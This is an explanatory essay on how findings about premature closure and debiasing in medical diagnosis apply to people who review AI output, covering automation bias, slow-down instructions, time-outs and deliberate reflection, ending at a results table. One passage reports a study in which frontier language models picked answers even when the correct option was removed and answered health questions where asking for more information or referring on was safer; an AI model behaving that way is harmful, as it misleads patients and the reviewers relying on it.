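# Lessons from clinical diagnostic debiasing for keeping human reviewers of AI vigilant

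## Premature closure and the job of checking AI output

Doctors sometimes accept a diagnosis before adequately considering the evidence, and it turns out to be wrong. Medical educators call accepting any answer this early premature closure. They have tried many remedies, known as debiasing, a term for any procedure that aims to reduce a systematic error of judgement. People who check the output of AI systems run a similar risk, since they often see a finished answer before they have looked at anything else. How much they can borrow from medicine depends on what goes wrong when a doctor accepts a diagnosis too soon, and on how closely checking an AI's output resembles diagnosing a patient.

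A 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in his upper abdomen. He blames stress, because he is losing clients and divorced two years ago. He had surgery for prostate cancer five years ago, and nobody has recently checked whether the cancer has come back. He has had a duodenal ulcer, smokes heavily and has drunk a good deal. His doctor finds spider naevi (small, spider-shaped clusters of blood vessels in the skin) on his chest, a liver with an irregular surface, slightly swollen ankles and shrunken testicles. His blood tests suggest liver damage.

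The man has cirrhosis of the liver, but it is tempting to conclude, wrongly, that his prostate cancer has returned. A careful doctor would keep both on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, until the examination and blood tests had distinguished between them. The irregular liver makes this harder, because cancer that had spread could also cause it. A doctor who gives the old cancer too much weight because it came up first is anchoring. One who then stops considering anything else has closed prematurely. The two errors usually occur together, and UCSF's *Primer 3*, a teaching text on diagnostic reasoning, puts them in a single row of its table of biases. But a doctor can anchor without closing prematurely, for example by leaning too hard on the cancer while still reading every blood result with care.

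### An experiment on closing early

The lawyer's case is a vignette, a patient case written for an experiment. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave it and 11 others to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each case had three versions: one without the misleading finding, one with it at the beginning and one with it at the end. Each student saw all 12 cases once, four in each version. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded how long the student spent on each.

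The main purpose of measuring time was to distinguish between two explanations of how a misleading finding causes diagnostic errors. If the finding makes people settle on a diagnosis too early, they should spend less time on the rest of the case, whereas if it makes them weigh rival diagnoses, they should spend more.

| Misleading finding | Mean accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors matching the misleading finding | Seconds per word |
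|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Early | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Late | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Accuracy fell wherever in the case the misleading finding appeared. Students also made the wrong diagnosis it suggested (recurrent prostate cancer, in the lawyer's case) more than twice as often, so their errors did not come only from general confusion. Reading time fell significantly only when the finding came early. The reduction was small, about eight seconds on a 150-word case, but it was in the direction premature closure predicts.

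Students who saw the distracting finding at the end made the matching mistake almost as often as those who saw it at the start, and neither that difference nor the one in accuracy was statistically significant. Yet reading time did not drop reliably among students who saw it at the end. A misleading finding can therefore do most of its harm without measurably shortening reading time, and a remedy that only made people read for longer might still leave many of these errors.

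Al Essa and colleagues list several reservations about their study. They had told the students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, adding that the first impression is often correct. This came close to telling them to settle on a diagnosis early, and the researchers accept that it may have inflated the effect. The participants were students, although their pattern of errors resembled that of residents (doctors in specialist training) in earlier studies. Less reading time also does not prove that participants stopped considering alternatives. They may have kept reading to confirm the diagnosis they already favoured (confirmation bias), which could also be quick.

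A further problem, visible in the first row of the table, is that the students scored 0.27 even with no distraction. Most of them could not diagnose most of these patients under any conditions, and it is hard to say how much a misleading finding distorts someone's reasoning when they have little knowledge to reason with. The main dispute about diagnostic error is over this same issue of whether errors come from faulty reasoning or from lack of knowledge.

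### Bias or missing knowledge

Both sides of the dispute distinguish fast thinking from slow thinking, but they disagree about where errors come from. In fast thinking, which psychologists call System 1 or Type 1, a clinician recognises a pattern and reaches a candidate diagnosis almost at once. In slow thinking, called System 2 or Type 2, the clinician works through the evidence deliberately.

On the bias account, diagnostic errors come mostly from fast thinking, which relies on shortcuts that usually work but fail in predictable ways, called biases. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 1*, describe the remedy as an override: the doctor notices that the situation is risky, steps back from the first impression and examines it through slow reasoning. Critics sometimes overlook their caveats that slow reasoning can also lead to errors and that the override is useless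 to a doctor who does not know the alternatives. They also conceded in 2013 that evidence for debiasing in medicine was lacking. The account is still standard teaching. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new emergency residents, attributes medical errors largely to faulty cognition rather than lack of knowledge.

The best support for it comes from real malpractice cases. Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2019), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, cite an analysis of more than 23,000 such cases in Massachusetts. A fifth of them involved diagnostic error, and the analysts found a lapse in clinical reasoning in 73% of those diagnostic cases. They attributed only 3% of all the malpractice cases to a knowledge deficit. Even if every one of these were a diagnostic case, they would make up 15% of the diagnostic cases, far below 73%.

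Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) defend the knowledge account in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*. They argue that fast thinking isn't to blame, because doctors make errors in both fast and slow reasoning when they lack access to the right knowledge. In the companion piece *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) compare the two kinds of thinking to engines and knowledge to the fuel. By knowledge they mean textbook facts and, more importantly, a large store of remembered patients, organised so that the right one comes to mind when a similar patient walks in.

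Pelaccia and colleagues also describe an experiment in which physicians from a society devoted to improving diagnosis looked for biases in written case histories. The physicians agreed with one another no better than chance. They found twice as many biases when the last sentence revealed that the diagnosis had been wrong as when it revealed that the diagnosis had been right. Anyone reading a malpractice file also knows the outcome, so a count of reasoning lapses from such files is probably too high.

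Royce and colleagues object in turn that some of the experiments that found no benefit from slower reasoning used textbook presentations, such as a classic case of carbon monoxide poisoning, which a senior resident can recognise early on without slow reasoning. They point instead to a study with four cases in which contradictory information appeared midway. Faculty physicians did no better in that study than residents or medical students, and the more experienced doctors tended to stick with their first impression, which counts against the idea that experience is the remedy.

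The bias and knowledge accounts disagree partly over words. Suppose a doctor knows what cirrhosis is but doesn't think of it when the lawyer comes in. This is premature closure under the bias account and a failure to retrieve the relevant knowledge under the knowledge account. Reading the file afterwards can't settle which description is better. Testing whether a particular change improves diagnoses might settle it, because the two accounts predict different results.

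Slowing down should help if fast thinking causes the errors, especially on cases where the obvious answer is wrong. If the cause is a lack of knowledge, extra time helps only a doctor who has something useful left to recall, and otherwise just makes the consultation longer. Pelaccia and colleagues report that the trials of slowing down support their side. The two accounts differ more sharply on reminders about bias. Croskerry's side holds that a warning can prompt a doctor to override fast thinking, provided the doctor recognises the danger and has an alternative to turn to. Norman's side expects a warning to do almost nothing, because knowing the word "anchoring" doesn't teach a doctor what spider naevi mean.

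On both accounts, added knowledge should help, but they differ on how much. The knowledge account predicts that it protects doctors directly, above all knowledge of the findings that distinguish look-alike diseases. Al Essa and colleagues say they have shown elsewhere that doctors with enough of this knowledge do not succumb. On the bias account, such knowledge is necessary but not sufficient, because a doctor who doesn't pause won't use it.

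The two camps overlap. Sílvia Mamede, an education researcher in Rotterdam, co-authored both the 2013 statement of the bias account and the 2026 experiment, which ends by stressing lack of knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and knowledge deficits contribute comparably to diagnostic failure. That seems about right on the evidence so far, so a remedy aimed at only one of them will probably have a limited effect.

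### What a reviewer of AI output does

A reviewer is a person who must accept, correct or reject an AI system's output, such as a suggested diagnosis, a contract summary or a change to a program. The reviewer sees the output first, then inspects the available evidence behind it and decides. Correcting the output takes more work than accepting it, which usually takes one click.

The typical failure in checking AI output is automation bias, which means relying on an automated system despite available evidence that it is wrong. It leads to commission errors, in which the reviewer acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

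*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which medical students used a simulated hospital prescribing system. They received a patient's history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In the faulty version of the system, no alert appeared for the dangerous medicine and a false alert appeared for a safe one. Students made an omission error if they prescribed the dangerous medicine, and a commission error if they withheld the safe one because of the alert. They could consult a standard drug reference on screen throughout, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should always check. They still made both errors more often than they did with no alerts.

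Some people who follow wrong advice have skipped the checking. But Lyell and colleagues also cite laboratory studies in which some participants opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as looking but not seeing. This resembles the late condition in the cirrhosis experiment, where the errors occurred without a reliable drop in reading time.

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), its provisions on human oversight of high-risk systems include the overseer's ability to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output. In the medical dispute, this would count as a reminder about bias. The paper's own questions for developers go further. One is whether the system offers alternative outputs instead of a single prediction, which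 would in effect give the reviewer a differential diagnosis.

### Where the two jobs differ

The largest difference is that a doctor usually forms the first hypothesis, from the patient's own words, while a reviewer usually receives it from the AI. Doctors are sometimes given a hypothesis too, and this is considered dangerous in medicine. Croskerry and colleagues reproduce a checklist that has doctors check whether the patient, a nurse or another physician suggested the diagnosis, and that lists premature closure as one of the risks if so.

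In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (2023), Ly, Shekelle and Song analysed 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with congestive heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause shortness of breath, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure in about 4% of cases. Doctors tested for a clot in 8.8% of those visits, compared with 13.4% of the others, after adjustment for differences between the patients. When they did test, they did so about 15 minutes later than in visits where the note did not mention heart failure.

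The labelled patients had clots about as often as the others, but emergency doctors found fewer of their clots at the time. Among labelled visits, 43 patients were diagnosed with a clot within 30 days, and doctors had caught 2 of those during the visit itself. Without the label, they caught 231 of 1,081. That is roughly 5% against 21%, before any adjustment. Two patients is a very small number to draw conclusions from, and nurses do not assign labels at random. The labelled patients had more severe heart failure and fewer of the recorded warning signs for a clot. They may also have described their own symptoms as heart failure to both the nurse and the doctor. But the result on testing rests on thousands of visits, and it came from a few words in a form, whereas an AI system typically gives a whole answer, often with reasons.

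An AI's answer may itself be a case of premature closure. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, took 500 multiple-choice questions from a medical examination set and removed the correct option from each. Five leading language models still picked one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. On 861 open-ended health questions, the models answered inappropriately in 30% of cases on average, when it would have been safer to ask for more information, decline or refer the person on. Instructions that stressed safety reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A reviewer who receives such an answer has to notice that the model answered when it should have asked a question.

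In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically described working out their own ideas before using a language model to challenge them. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. These are self-reports, however, and the participants in the prescribing experiment might have said the same about themselves.

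Doctors and reviewers also differ in their access to evidence. A doctor with doubts about the lawyer can ask how much he drinks, feel his liver again or order a scan. A reviewer may have the source documents, or may have only the output and a general sense of the subject. Even when the evidence is available, disagreeing with the output takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort. A doctor who changes a diagnosis before writing anything down has no such extra work to do.

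Error rates are hard to compare, partly because the experiments deliberately exaggerate them. Each student in the cirrhosis experiment met a misleading finding in 8 of 12 cases, every scenario in the prescribing experiment contained a dangerous medicine, and none of Handler's questions had a right answer. Errors are less common in ordinary practice. Royce and colleagues give a rate of 10% to 15% for common diseases when actors posing as patients visit clinics, and Pelaccia and colleagues say that up to one in five emergency diagnoses may be incorrect. There is no comparable general figure for AI systems. An AI system's error rate depends on the task and the version, and can change suddenly with an update, so reviewers may unknowingly rely on an outdated sense of how often to expect errors.

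Feedback could correct that sense, but neither clinicians nor reviewers get much of it. UCSF notes that clinicians do not routinely hear about their missed or wrong diagnoses, and that most healthcare organisations have no systematic way of detecting them. Sick patients tend to come back, as the veterans with undetected clots did, though a different doctor may see them. But a wrong summary that a reviewer has approved looks the same in the file as a correct one. Where organisations do collect reviewers' disagreements with the AI, they may do so to improve the system. The recruitment paper, for example, includes a question for developers about whether human evaluations that diverge from the AI's output feed into updates. Collecting disagreements gives no feedback to reviewers who wrongly agreed.

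Reviewing AI output also differs from diagnosis in volume. The number of patients who turn up limits how many diagnoses a doctor makes in a shift, and each patient brings a new history. An AI system can produce output faster than anyone can read it, and much of it looks alike. The students in the United Arab Emirates diagnosed only a dozen patients, while a reviewer may face the same kind of decision many times in a morning and again the next day.

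## Telling doctors to slow down or look again

The easiest remedy for premature closure is to ask people to take more care. Medical educators have done this in several ways, which writers on diagnostic error tend to group together. For example, *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) discusses a general instruction and a memory aid under the heading of slow-down strategies, and treats "time out" as another name for reflective practice. But these procedures require doctors to do different things, and they can fail for different reasons.

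A general instruction tells the doctor to be careful and thorough, usually once, before the work begins. A mnemonic is a word whose letters each stand for a question that the doctor has to stop and consider before moving on. In a voluntary second look, the doctor can change earlier diagnoses but has to decide which ones need changing. A diagnostic time-out is a pause that the hospital or clinic requires at a set point or for a set kind of patient, so it doesn't depend on the doctor feeling doubt. The evidence on the first three comes almost entirely from single-session studies using vignettes. Time-outs have had some use with real patients, but very few researchers have measured the results.

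### Instructions to be thorough

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, compared two instructions given to second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. In 2010 they asked 96 residents to diagnose 20 internal medicine cases on a computer, as quickly as possible but without making mistakes. In 2011 they asked 108 residents to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent about 30% longer on each case (89 seconds against 69) but was right about as often (45.0% of the time against 44.5%).

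The researchers did not assign residents to the two groups at random, although the paper's title calls the study a controlled trial. They compared volunteers from one year with volunteers from the next, so a slightly weaker group in 2011 could have hidden a small benefit. *Disrupting Diagnostic Reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by randomising 152 residents and 46 experienced emergency physicians to one instruction or the other.

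*The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy*, a doctoral thesis (Monteiro, 2013), describes an earlier version of that experiment and gives the wording of the instructions. The quick group had to imagine a busy emergency department with a large backlog. They had about 30 minutes for 20 cases, and a clock ran on the screen. The slow group had 45 minutes and no clock, and were told to "consider all the data before you arrive at your diagnosis". They took 73 seconds a case, compared with 55 in the quick group.

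| Participants | Accuracy when told to be quick | Accuracy when told to be careful | Extra time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 residents (Norman and colleagues) | 44.5% | 45.0% | 20 seconds |
| 152 residents (Monteiro) | 43% | 43% | 18 seconds, both groups of doctors together |
| 46 emergency physicians (Monteiro) | 70% | 71% | as above |

Both experiments compared careful doctors with hurried ones, and neither included a group working at its normal pace. That contrast should have made a benefit from care easier to find, but neither experiment found one. The randomised experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points, so a smaller benefit remains possible. The gap between residents and experienced physicians was nearly 30 points, and the experienced physicians were also faster.

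The software also interrupted half of the cases. A simulated page gave the doctor a four-digit telephone extension to remember, and then a multiple-choice question covered the case until the doctor answered it correctly. The interruptions added about eight seconds and made no difference to accuracy. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* describes three more experiments, with 42, 78 and 30 participants, that also found no effect on accuracy. But an interrupted doctor on a ward may forget to order a test or ask the next question. None of these experiments could show that, because the complete vignette is still on the screen when the doctor comes back to it.

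The objection from Royce and colleagues about easy textbook cases doesn't fit these results very well, since residents got fewer than half the marks. But a case can be hard without being misleading. The research group drew on a pool of cases that ranged from straightforward emergencies to rare diseases. It chose cases that had a single correct diagnosis, and didn't mention whether they also had a tempting wrong one. So these experiments weren't designed to include misleading cases, where slowing down should help most according to the bias account.

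Geoffrey Norman, who led the 2014 experiment and co-wrote the randomised one, is a leading defender of the knowledge account. That is no reason to doubt the numbers, but the results would be more persuasive if a group that expected the opposite had replicated them.

A stronger warning may not work any better. *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which doctors became more accurate after being warned that the cases were extremely difficult, but that study's researchers could not repeat the effect with new cases.

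If an instruction like this adds twenty seconds per case, a doctor with ten patients would spend about three extra minutes, but someone reviewing 200 AI outputs a day would spend more than an hour. On this evidence, the extra time would bring little benefit.

### A mnemonic with misleading cases

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, wrote ten misleading cases, each built around a particular bias, and tried to avoid any need for advanced knowledge. Their tool used cognitive forcing, a required step that makes a person reason before accepting an answer. It was based on the word SLOW. S stands for "sure?", to counter overconfidence; L for "look", "lacking" and "link"; O for "opposite", to counter anchoring; and W for the worst-case scenario, to stop a doctor giving up the search after the first plausible finding. People in the SLOW group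 had to complete an on-screen checklist for each case before they could go on.

The participants ranged from medical students to senior doctors, and many were recruited through social media. Those with the tool averaged 2.8 cases right out of ten, compared with 3.1 for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool had no significant effect on any single case.

The small sample weakens this trial. The researchers wanted about 168 participants and recruited 300, but roughly three-quarters gave up early or typed nonsense, which left 37 in each group. The result is still informative because the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about one case worse to about half a case better, excludes the improvement the researchers had hoped for, one extra correct case in ten. However, the calculation leaves out everyone who dropped out, and people who stick with a tedious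 online test may not be typical.

A more serious problem is that the tool did not clearly slow people down. The SLOW group took 1,472 seconds over ten cases and the control group 1,359, a difference that was not statistically significant. O’Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people clicked through the prompts to reach the next case. If so, we learn little from the trial about whether the questions help someone who thinks about them. But it does show what may happen when busy people have to fill in a form with nobody watching, and most reviewers of AI output work in those conditions.

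The tool did much better in interviews. O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 students and doctors at an Edinburgh hospital to think aloud as they worked through the cases, and gave SLOW to 15 of them. These users liked it, and many went back to the start of a case and reframed it. The "opposite" prompt seemed especially useful. Some who kept the wrong diagnosis still added precautions that made their plan for the patient safer, which a score for correct answers would not show.

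The interviewees and the trial participants were different people, and nobody measured both opinion and accuracy in the same group, so we can't conclude that the tool made people feel more accurate without making them so. The interviews also had an observer in the room, who in some cases had known the doctor for years, and talking through a case may itself force a person to reason slowly. Any of these differences could explain why SLOW looked good in Edinburgh and had no effect online. Whatever the explanation, an organisation that judged a tool like this by asking its users would have kept it.

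### Choosing which diagnoses to revisit

In everyday work, doctors mostly decide for themselves when to think again. Monteiro and colleagues tested how well 47 residents in Hamilton, Ontario, make that decision. The residents first diagnosed 16 cases under mild time pressure. The researchers then asked them to reconsider every diagnosis carefully and either confirm or change it. While doing so, half the residents, chosen at random, could reread the whole case, and the other half saw only the patient's main complaint and a photograph.

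The residents first got 309 of 745 diagnoses fully right. They then changed 60 diagnoses, or 8%, and at least 18 of the 47 residents changed nothing. Sixteen changes turned a wrong or partly right diagnosis into a fully right one, and three did the reverse. The total rose from 309 to 322, or from about 41% to 43%, which was a statistically significant but tiny gain.

The residents did pick the right cases, to a degree. They revised 18% of the diagnoses that were completely wrong, 10% of those that were partly right and about 2% of those that were correct. So their doubts pointed in the right direction, and few revisions did any damage. The trouble is how rarely they had doubts. They left almost seven in eight of their wrong or partly right answers alone, and when they did revise one, they reached the correct diagnosis less than a third of the time. (The paper's discussion puts the share of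 incorrect diagnoses "revised correctly" at 18%, but that is the share of completely wrong ones that residents revised at all.)

Monteiro and colleagues plausibly attribute this to lack of knowledge, but the second look was also very short. Residents spent 97 seconds on a case the first time and 17 seconds the second, despite being asked to reconsider all the evidence, partly because half of them had little to reread. Those who could reopen the full case revised their diagnoses more often but were no more accurate. None of the residents could look anything up. On a ward, a resident who has forgotten what causes a sign could find out in a minute, and a reviewer with the source documents could do something similar. The experiment therefore probably understates what a second look could achieve if people used it to get new information.

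In *Think Twice*, a comparable group of physicians revisited difficult cases without instructions on how to reconsider them. Their average score rose from 0.21 to 0.23 out of 1. Groups that had to look for particular kinds of evidence gained between 0.04 and 0.07, although the differences between groups were not significant. An unguided second look at a vignette may raise scores by about two percentage points.

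### Short reading time as a sign of closure

In the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, students who fell for a misleading finding early in a case spent less time on the rest of it. That seems to conflict with the work on slowing down. Norman's residents spent 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong than on those they got right, in both the quick group and the careful group. If settling on a diagnosis early causes errors, they should have spent less time on the cases they got wrong.

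Slower wrong answers don't show that taking more time causes errors, mainly because hard cases take longer and also produce more errors. Suppose a doctor spends 60 seconds on each of ten easy cases and gets eight right, then spends 100 seconds on each of ten hard cases and gets two right. Her correct answers took 68 seconds on average and her wrong ones 92. This could happen even if extra time improved her chances on every case.

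Staal, Alsma and colleagues (*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 2021) tried to distinguish doctors who were misled from those who were stuck. They worked with 117 internal medicine residents in the Netherlands and the United States. The residents first judged how likely a suggested diagnosis was in each of six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled a case they had just seen but had a different cause. The researchers hoped to produce availability bias, in which a doctor chooses a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind.

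Residents gave the planted wrong diagnosis about as often whether or not they had seen the similar case, so the attempt to bias them failed. The main analysis therefore compared all correct answers with all incorrect ones, and found that the correct ones were faster, at 115 seconds against 129. The comparison was within each resident, so the difference can't be explained by faster residents being better at diagnosis.

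Case difficulty can still explain the link between time and accuracy. Staal and colleagues doubt this because residents judged their own performance poorly. But a hard case can slow a doctor down whether or not she knows how well she is doing, and the residents rated the cases they got right as less complex and less effortful.

The more interesting result comes from an exploratory analysis of the few cases where the planted diagnosis appeared somewhat more often. Residents who gave that diagnosis took 115 seconds, the same as for correct answers, while other wrong answers took 136 seconds. The difference between the two kinds of error was not significant and rests on 28 residents who made the planted error. Some of them were probably not misled, since the priming failed overall. Still, the result fits what Al Essa's students did. A misled doctor has an answer and stops, much as she would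 with a correct one, while a stuck doctor keeps searching. If most errors in a set of cases come from being stuck, the average wrong answer will be slow even though misled doctors answer quickly.

So the findings don't really conflict. Al Essa and colleagues compared the same case with and without a misleading finding, which keeps the difficulty the same. A shorter reading time may be a sign of early closure only in that kind of comparison. Across different cases, time mostly reflects difficulty. An organisation that logs how long reviewers spend on AI output might therefore give a second check to an approval that was much faster than usual for that document. But a slow approval isn't necessarily a good one, and correct approvals are often quick too.

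None of this shows that more time would solve the problem, since a misled doctor may use it only to confirm her diagnosis. Researchers can only learn whether time helps by adding it. They did so in the instruction experiments and saw no benefit.

However, these experiments don't show whether slowing down would help doctors who are being misled. The instruction experiments added time only on cases that weren't designed to mislead, and the SLOW trial, which used misleading cases, added almost no time. Al Essa's students made errors without a reliable drop in reading time, which suggests that the benefit would be small.

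### Time-outs with real patients

A time-out requires doctors to reconsider a diagnosis rather than leaving that decision to them. The idea comes from surgery, where a team stops at a fixed moment to check that it has the right patient and the right operation. *Design and Development of a Diagnostic Time-Out to Address Diagnostic Errors* describes the diagnostic version as a structured way for clinicians to acknowledge and deal with uncertainty. Very few researchers have tested one in real clinics or wards, and their studies are small and poorly controlled.

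Huang, Kriegel and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting*, tried a diagnostic pause in a primary care practice in Boston. When a patient came in for urgent care for the second time in two weeks, the clinician received a short form prompting the pause. A quick return is a sensible trigger because it may mean the first diagnosis was wrong. Over nine months, in two phases, the researchers sent 135 alerts and clinicians answered 82. Clinicians reported doing something new because of 13% of the alerts, which is about 18 patients.

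When the researchers checked the charts six months later, the initial diagnosis had changed in 13% of cases. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the pauses lowered that figure or whether the 18 new actions helped the patients. The clinicians found the pause brief and fairly easy to fit in, but they would have preferred to do it in real time and for patients at higher risk.

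The largest of these studies, Garber, Lam and colleagues' *An EHR-Integrated Intervention to Prevent Diagnostic Errors in Acute Care* (EHR stands for electronic health record), took place on general medical wards. It combined a five-step time-out with a patient questionnaire and an algorithm that estimated the risk of a diagnostic error. Trained doctors reviewed 339 cases from before the intervention and 336 from after it, and estimated that about 19% involved a diagnostic error and about 10% a harmful one.

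Errors fell after the change, but not significantly. Harmful errors fell among high-risk patients, but this came from an unplanned analysis, and checking enough subgroups will usually turn up one that improved. The pandemic also disrupted the training and the wards. Even a clear drop in errors would not have shown whether the time-out, the questionnaire or the algorithm had caused it.

*A diagnostic time-out to improve differential diagnosis in pediatric abdominal pain* (Kasick, Melvin and Perera, 2021) measured the quality of the differential diagnoses doctors wrote for children admitted with stomach pain, which is easier to measure than diagnostic accuracy. The quality improved marginally. A better list of possible diagnoses may lead to a better final diagnosis, but doesn't guarantee one. Despite its name, the University of Iowa's completed randomised trial, *Diagnostic Time-Out*, compared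 a diagnostic checklist with usual care.

Hartigan and colleagues mention two more encouraging results from practice. In one, hospital doctors used a guided form to review patients who had been readmitted, and readmissions within 30 days fell and stayed lower. In the other, emergency physicians systematically cross-checked cases with one another, and patients had fewer adverse events. Neither result comes from a test of doctors pausing over a diagnosis. A colleague who cross-checks a case brings their own knowledge and first impression, which a doctor cannot get by rereading her own notes.

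Even if time-outs help, someone has to decide when to call one. In the experiment by Staal and colleagues, residents were about 12 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they were right than when they were wrong, so their own doubts offer some guidance. But they were not significantly more likely to want to look something up in cases they got wrong (68%) than in cases they got right (59%). *Development and Piloting of a Real-Time EHR-Based Predictive Algorithm for Diagnostic Error* describes software that ignores the doctor's confidence and instead scores each patient on warning signs such as confusion, a language barrier, a recent emergency visit or a change of medical team. It shows a green, yellow or red flag, and a high score prompts a time-out. The developers asked ward staff whether the flags made sense for particular patients, which tests whether clinicians would accept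 such a system but not whether it prevents errors.

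## Requiring alternative diagnoses and evidence against the first one

A diagnostic time-out makes a doctor stop, but she still has to decide how to use the time. Deliberate reflection is a fixed procedure in which she lists the evidence for and against her first diagnosis, does the same for some alternatives, then ranks them all. Sílvia Mamede and her Rotterdam colleague Henk Schmidt developed the procedure, and it has more experimental support than any of the ways of slowing down. However, most of that support comes from their own group, and some other researchers have found no benefit.

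### The steps, worked on one patient

Mamede and Schmidt (2022), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, set out the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that count against it.
4. List the findings that should be there if the diagnosis were right, but aren't.
5. Suppose the first diagnosis is wrong, name an alternative, and make the same three lists for it.
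6. Repeat this for every other alternative worth considering.
7. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

The lawyer with abdominal pain can serve as an example, although the students tested by Al Essa and colleagues did not use the procedure. A doctor whose first thought was recurrent prostate cancer might fill in the lists like this.

| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected, but not in the case | Final rank |
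|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent prostate cancer (first diagnosis) | Cancer surgery five years ago, no recent checks; irregular liver and abnormal liver tests, if the cancer has spread there | Spider naevi | Bone pain; weight loss; a raised PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer) | 2 |
| Cirrhosis | Heavy drinking; spider naevi; irregular liver; abnormal liver tests; swollen ankles; shrunken testicles; impotence | Spleen not enlarged | Signs of fluid in the abdomen; jaundice | 1 |
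| Return of the duodenal ulcer | Earlier ulcer; pain in the upper abdomen; smoking; anaemia | Spider naevi; irregular liver; abnormal liver tests | Pain that varies with meals; black stools | 3 |

While cancer is the only diagnosis on the page, the irregular liver and the blood tests seem to confirm it. Once the doctor also lists them under cirrhosis, she can see that they don't help her choose between the two. The spider naevi do help, because a failing liver can produce them by disturbing the body's hormones, while cancer in the liver usually doesn't. The same hormonal disturbance explains the shrunken testicles and the impotence.

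The fourth step needs some care because the lack of a PSA result in the case doesn't mean the result would be normal. Perhaps nobody did the test. A doctor on a ward could order it, but someone working from a vignette can only note that the result is missing.

The table also depends on what the doctor knows. A student who has never learned what spider naevi mean will leave them out, and may rank cancer first with a longer list of reasons than before. The procedure doesn't force anyone to change their mind, either. In Mamede and Schmidt's own example, a fourth-year student filled in the table for a man with attacks of breathlessness. The student started with asthma and still ranked it first at the end.

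### What each step might contribute

Mamede and Schmidt say it is still unclear why the procedure has the effects it does. Making the lists may help simply by sending the doctor back to the case, where she notices something she had missed. Listing the evidence against her diagnosis may show her that it doesn't fit. Naming alternatives may also bring to mind knowledge that the first diagnosis did not.

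Mamede and Schmidt describe a study that offers some direct evidence for that last idea. Students wrote down what they knew about several diseases that cause jaundice. Those who had just diagnosed such cases by deliberate reflection produced more correct statements than those who had only listed a differential diagnosis. But recalling more about a disease doesn't necessarily lead to a better diagnosis.

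Asking doctors to look for evidence against their first diagnosis has helped less than its advocates expected. In an earlier review, Mamede and Schmidt concluded that reflection helped most when the instructions confronted doctors with evidence from the case. *Think Twice* then tested this with guided second looks. Physicians who listed only findings in favour of their diagnosis gained the most (0.07 out of 1), and those who listed only findings against it gained the least (0.04). Those differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that looking for contradictions is the main reason reflection helps.

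These physicians did not have to name an alternative diagnosis. They spent about two minutes reconsidering each case and improved by about 20%. In earlier trials of the full procedure, reconsidering a case took five to seven minutes, and similar doctors improved by 40% or more. The larger improvement might be due to naming alternatives or to the extra time.

Asking for alternatives at the outset doesn't seem to help either. Mamede and Schmidt's 2022 review discusses an experiment by Ilgen and colleagues with almost 400 clinicians. The reflection group listed the three most likely diagnoses, then wrote down which features supported each one and which it didn't explain. They were no more accurate than clinicians who gave their first impression. Mamede and Schmidt reply that this wasn't really their procedure, because doctors who must list three diagnoses at once don't use the findings that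 don't fit to think of a new one. The objection is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the result, and they agree that researchers still need to compare different versions of the instructions.

### Trials with residents and students

The best-known test is an experiment that Mamede's group ran in Rotterdam in 2009 and published as *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). Thirty-six internal medicine residents, half in their first year and half in their second, first judged suggested diagnoses for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which looked like an earlier case but had a different cause. Finally, they diagnosed those four again using structured reflection. The scores below are out of 4.

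| Residents | Lookalike cases, quick diagnosis | Other cases, quick diagnosis | Lookalike cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2.03 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| Second year | 1.55 | 2.19 | 2.03 |

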